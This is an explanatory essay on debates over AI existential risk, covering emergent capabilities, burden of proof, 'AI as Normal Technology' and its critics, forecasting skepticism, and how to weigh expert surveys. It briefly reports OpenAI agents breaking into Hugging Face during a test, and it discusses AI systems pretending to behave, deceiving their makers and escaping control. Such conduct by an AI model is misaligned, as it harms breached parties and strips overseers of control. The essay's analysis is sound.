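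Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side, but the history of his own field changed his mind. He points out that large increases in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour, as when enough uranium packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. In a 2021 experiment, a neural network trained on small arithmetic-like problems had learned its practice examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but could solve almost no new ones. Anyone plotting its progress on new problems would have expected it to keep failing. After about 100,000 steps it suddenly began to improve, and by a million it was nearly perfect.

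Steinhardt argues in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that such surprises are becoming more frequent. If they are, people who extrapolate from trends should expect more trends to break. A reader replied that all his examples came from engineering and none showed philosophers making better predictions. Steinhardt answered that both approaches have strengths. He thought researchers relied about 95% on observation and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and he wanted a more even split.

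The reader had a point, because showing that trends are unreliable doesn't show that thought experiments are reliable. If a network can surprise everyone by suddenly learning arithmetic, a superintelligence could surprise people who have spent twenty years imagining one, and the surprise could be pleasant.

### Who has to prove what

Both sides think they are the cautious ones, as Fermi and Szilard each did in 1939. It is hard to say who is right about an unprecedented danger, because each side can demand proof that the other can't have, such as an earlier extinction caused by AI or a superintelligence that turned out to be safe.

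Societies have different rules about who must prove their case when there is doubt, because mistakes have different consequences. A criminal court presumes that the defendant is innocent, so the prosecution has to prove guilt, but a medicines regulator doesn't presume that a new drug is safe, so the manufacturer has to show that it is.

A researcher could think that AI will probably be fine and still support expensive precautions. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam and estimates a 5% chance that the dam will collapse this winter. The engineer would be correct to predict that it will probably hold. But if a collapse would cost $100 million and lowering the water costs $2 million, the engineer should lower it, because leaving it where it is carries an expected loss of $5 million (5% of $100 million). The same is true for any chance of collapse above 2%.

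The calculation depends on the 5%, however, which engineers can estimate because they have seen plenty of cracked dams. If nobody had ever seen one, the estimate would be only an opinion. One expert might put the chance at 0.01% and another at 50%, making the expected loss either $10,000 or $50 million.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), probably the fullest statement of informed doubt. They say a sound probability needs either a record of similar cases, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither, they argue, which is why the estimates vary so widely.

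In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement now can reveal whether somebody will start one in ten years.

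Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Bensinger would place it on the companies, because they are gambling with everyone else's lives. Both sides object to a real wrong, and better forecasts alone would not settle which is worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity as normal, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that capability necessarily turns into power, meaning the ability to change the world. For that, a system also needs permissions, money and machines, which people hand over slowly. One company's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in testing, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for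 sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals wary, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar caution wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

They apply the same reasoning to the paper-clip machine. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. If a system only pretends to behave, these critics see that as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help people detect it. They want companies to give each system the least access it needs, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs.

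The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that people will adopt advanced AI slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that a risk can be given low priority because it is speculative. The last claim is questionable because researchers may not be able to study the danger from a safe distance, as astronomers could with the asteroid YR4. Some of the facts that would settle the argument about AI, such as whether a system much cleverer than its makers would deceive them, may be available only to somebody who has built one.

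The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the harm happened at the stage meant to catch dangerous systems before they can do any. But OpenAI noticed, stopped the agents and improved its monitoring, which is how a normal technology becomes safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that their advice is risky if they are mistaken. They favour spreading AI widely, so that no single failure or company matters too much, but this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting AI to a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A compromise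 between the two policies could easily fail to achieve the aims of either.

### Winning every argument without being right

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) explains why he distrusts estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He is a forecaster who knows the arguments well, and his own estimate was around 10%. By most people's standards he is alarmed about AI, so the word "sceptic" can cover a wide range of views.

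He distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. His example is the land value tax. In theory it does no economic damage, because nobody can respond to it by producing less land. But someone has to estimate what each plot would be worth without its buildings, and mistakes in those estimates could cause the damage the theory rules out. He thinks such problems are fairly severe when people use imprecise concepts to predict events ten or thirty years ahead. Many of the arguments he first learned were also about imagined designs quite unlike today's neural networks, and he isn't sure which of them still apply.

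He also thinks an argument can hold for an unlimited intelligence but have little bearing on the next thirty years. Katja Grace has noticed a related habit among people worried about AI, who tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. For example, if a pause in AI development can't last forever, they talk as if it would achieve nothing.

One of Sempere's doubts is about who does the arguing. People who find the case for AI doom convincing may spend ten years improving it, while those who think it is nonsense move on. Members of his forecasting group compared this to Christian theology, in which full-time defenders have prepared answers to all the common objections and so win most conversations, whether or not God exists.

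As an invented example, suppose ten sceptics each have a different objection, and each objection has an independent 10% chance of being fatal to the argument. A believer who debates them one at a time can be 90% sure after each debate that the objection isn't fatal. But the chance that at least one is fatal is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The believer needs to weigh all the objections together, which is easy to forget when they come up in separate conversations.

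One person who replied to Sempere thought he was making too much of the imbalance in effort between the two sides. Plenty of people have looked for arguments against AI risk, though not for as long or as carefully, and the debate is now old enough that anyone can read both sides and judge for themselves. An imbalance matters much less in the search for the thousandth argument than in the search for the tenth. The same person added that the weakness of existing systems is a reason to expect AGI later. A delay would lower the risk somewhat by giving people more time to work on alignment, but they would still have to solve the problem.

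Sempere admits that his essay began with unease, and that putting a feeling into words can turn into making excuses for it. He also worries that his distrust of the people making the arguments may have left him unable to learn from them.

### Explaining opponents by their psychology

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that people dismiss the case for human extinction by AGI because they can't bear it, and so are "rejecting the emotional consequences of the logic". In this account, readers who make a joke or just say that they have read the argument are protecting themselves, and readers who ask why no famous expert has said the same thing are deferring to authority. The essayist says that AI experts who disagree are protecting their pride and years of work, and that some of them may secretly agree. The essayist also predicts that critics will make personal attacks, and calls this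 a defence mechanism too.

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* argues that people who expect an AI apocalypse are projecting personal and social anxieties onto a new technology. It compares their thinking to paranoia and obsessive-compulsive disorder, but offers no clinical study of people who fear AI. It also argues that experts can fall into catastrophic thinking too, and that safety researchers may exaggerate to attract funding. It advises anxious readers to avoid online communities where people reinforce each other's fears. This might calm them down, but it would also keep them away from the best arguments that AI is dangerous.

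The second essay is more moderate. It accepts that the fear of nuclear war was rational and that some worries about AI deserve attention. But both essays treat the main question as settled and try to explain what is wrong with people who disagree. The first assumes that the argument for extinction is sound, and the second assumes that the extreme fears are unfounded.

Both theories also turn disagreement into confirmation, and it is hard to think of anything a critic could say that would count against either. A. Nobody would attribute a neuroscientist's objection to denial, and would explain silence the same way. If a leading AI researcher tells the other essayist that the danger is real, the essayist can conclude that even experts catastrophise.

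The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. A man who is too frightened to see a doctor can still be healthy. Even if A. Nobody were right about everyone's psychology, it wouldn't support the argument that AGI threatens extinction, because people who can't bear a conclusion will reject it whether it is true or false.

It is reasonable to ask whether wishful thinking or anxiety explains a belief once someone has shown on other grounds that the belief is wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, begins by saying that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish its author admits to sharing. It then goes through what the author sees as the essay's main flaws, and only this second part could show that Narayanan and Kapoor are mistaken.

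### What a majority of experts can tell us

Where a belief came from matters when people use the number of believers as evidence. Field reported that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. In a hypothetical survey of 100 experts, 60 reject the risk, and 45 of those 60 have never heard the argument for it. Of the 40 who accept the risk, 25 have never heard the argument either, and are worried because of the news or a film.

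The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer supports the argument. It is the chance of getting that answer if the argument is sound, divided by the chance of getting it if the argument is unsound. A ratio above 1 favours the argument, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither.

Of the 70 experts who have never come across the argument, 64% reject the risk, and they would have done so however good or bad the argument was. Experts who know the argument can respond to its quality, though not perfectly. Suppose each of them has a 60% chance of accepting the risk if the argument is sound and a 40% chance if it isn't.

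| Experts | Number | Chance of this answer if the argument is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never met the argument, reject the risk | 45 | 64% | 64% | 1 |
| Never met the argument, accept the risk | 25 | 36% | 36% | 1 |
| Know the argument, reject the risk | 15 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Know the argument, accept the risk | 15 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

If the experts judge independently, we can multiply their ratios. The ratios for the 45 uninformed rejections multiply to 1, as do those for the 25 uninformed acceptances. The ratios for the 15 informed experts on one side cancel those for the 15 on the other. Someone who initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or unsound should therefore still think so after reading the survey.

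A newspaper would report that experts reject the risk by 60 to 40. A reader who assumed that all 100 knew the argument would count 20 more rejections than acceptances and conclude that the odds against the argument were about 3,300 to 1 (1.5²⁰). Those odds would come entirely from people who had never heard the argument. If those people had happened to be worried instead, the same mistake would have produced overwhelming odds in favour of the argument.

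Even informed opinion is easy to overrate. Suppose that 20 of the 30 informed experts accepted the risk and 10 rejected it, and that each independent opinion changed the odds by a factor of 1.5. If all 30 had made up their minds separately, even odds would become about 58 to 1 in favour of the argument (1.5¹⁰). If they had taken their opinions from three teachers, two of whom accepted the risk, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1.

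Even that evidence could disappear if Sempere is right about who stays to argue. If the people who go on to study the argument are those who find it attractive, two thirds of the informed experts might accept it whether or not it was sound, and their ratio would also be 1.

Experts who have never heard the argument may still know things that bear on it. Someone who has trained neural networks for twenty years probably has a well-founded opinion about whether current methods can produce a system that pursues goals of its own. That opinion is evidence about one step of the argument, and researchers can collect it with a survey question about that step.
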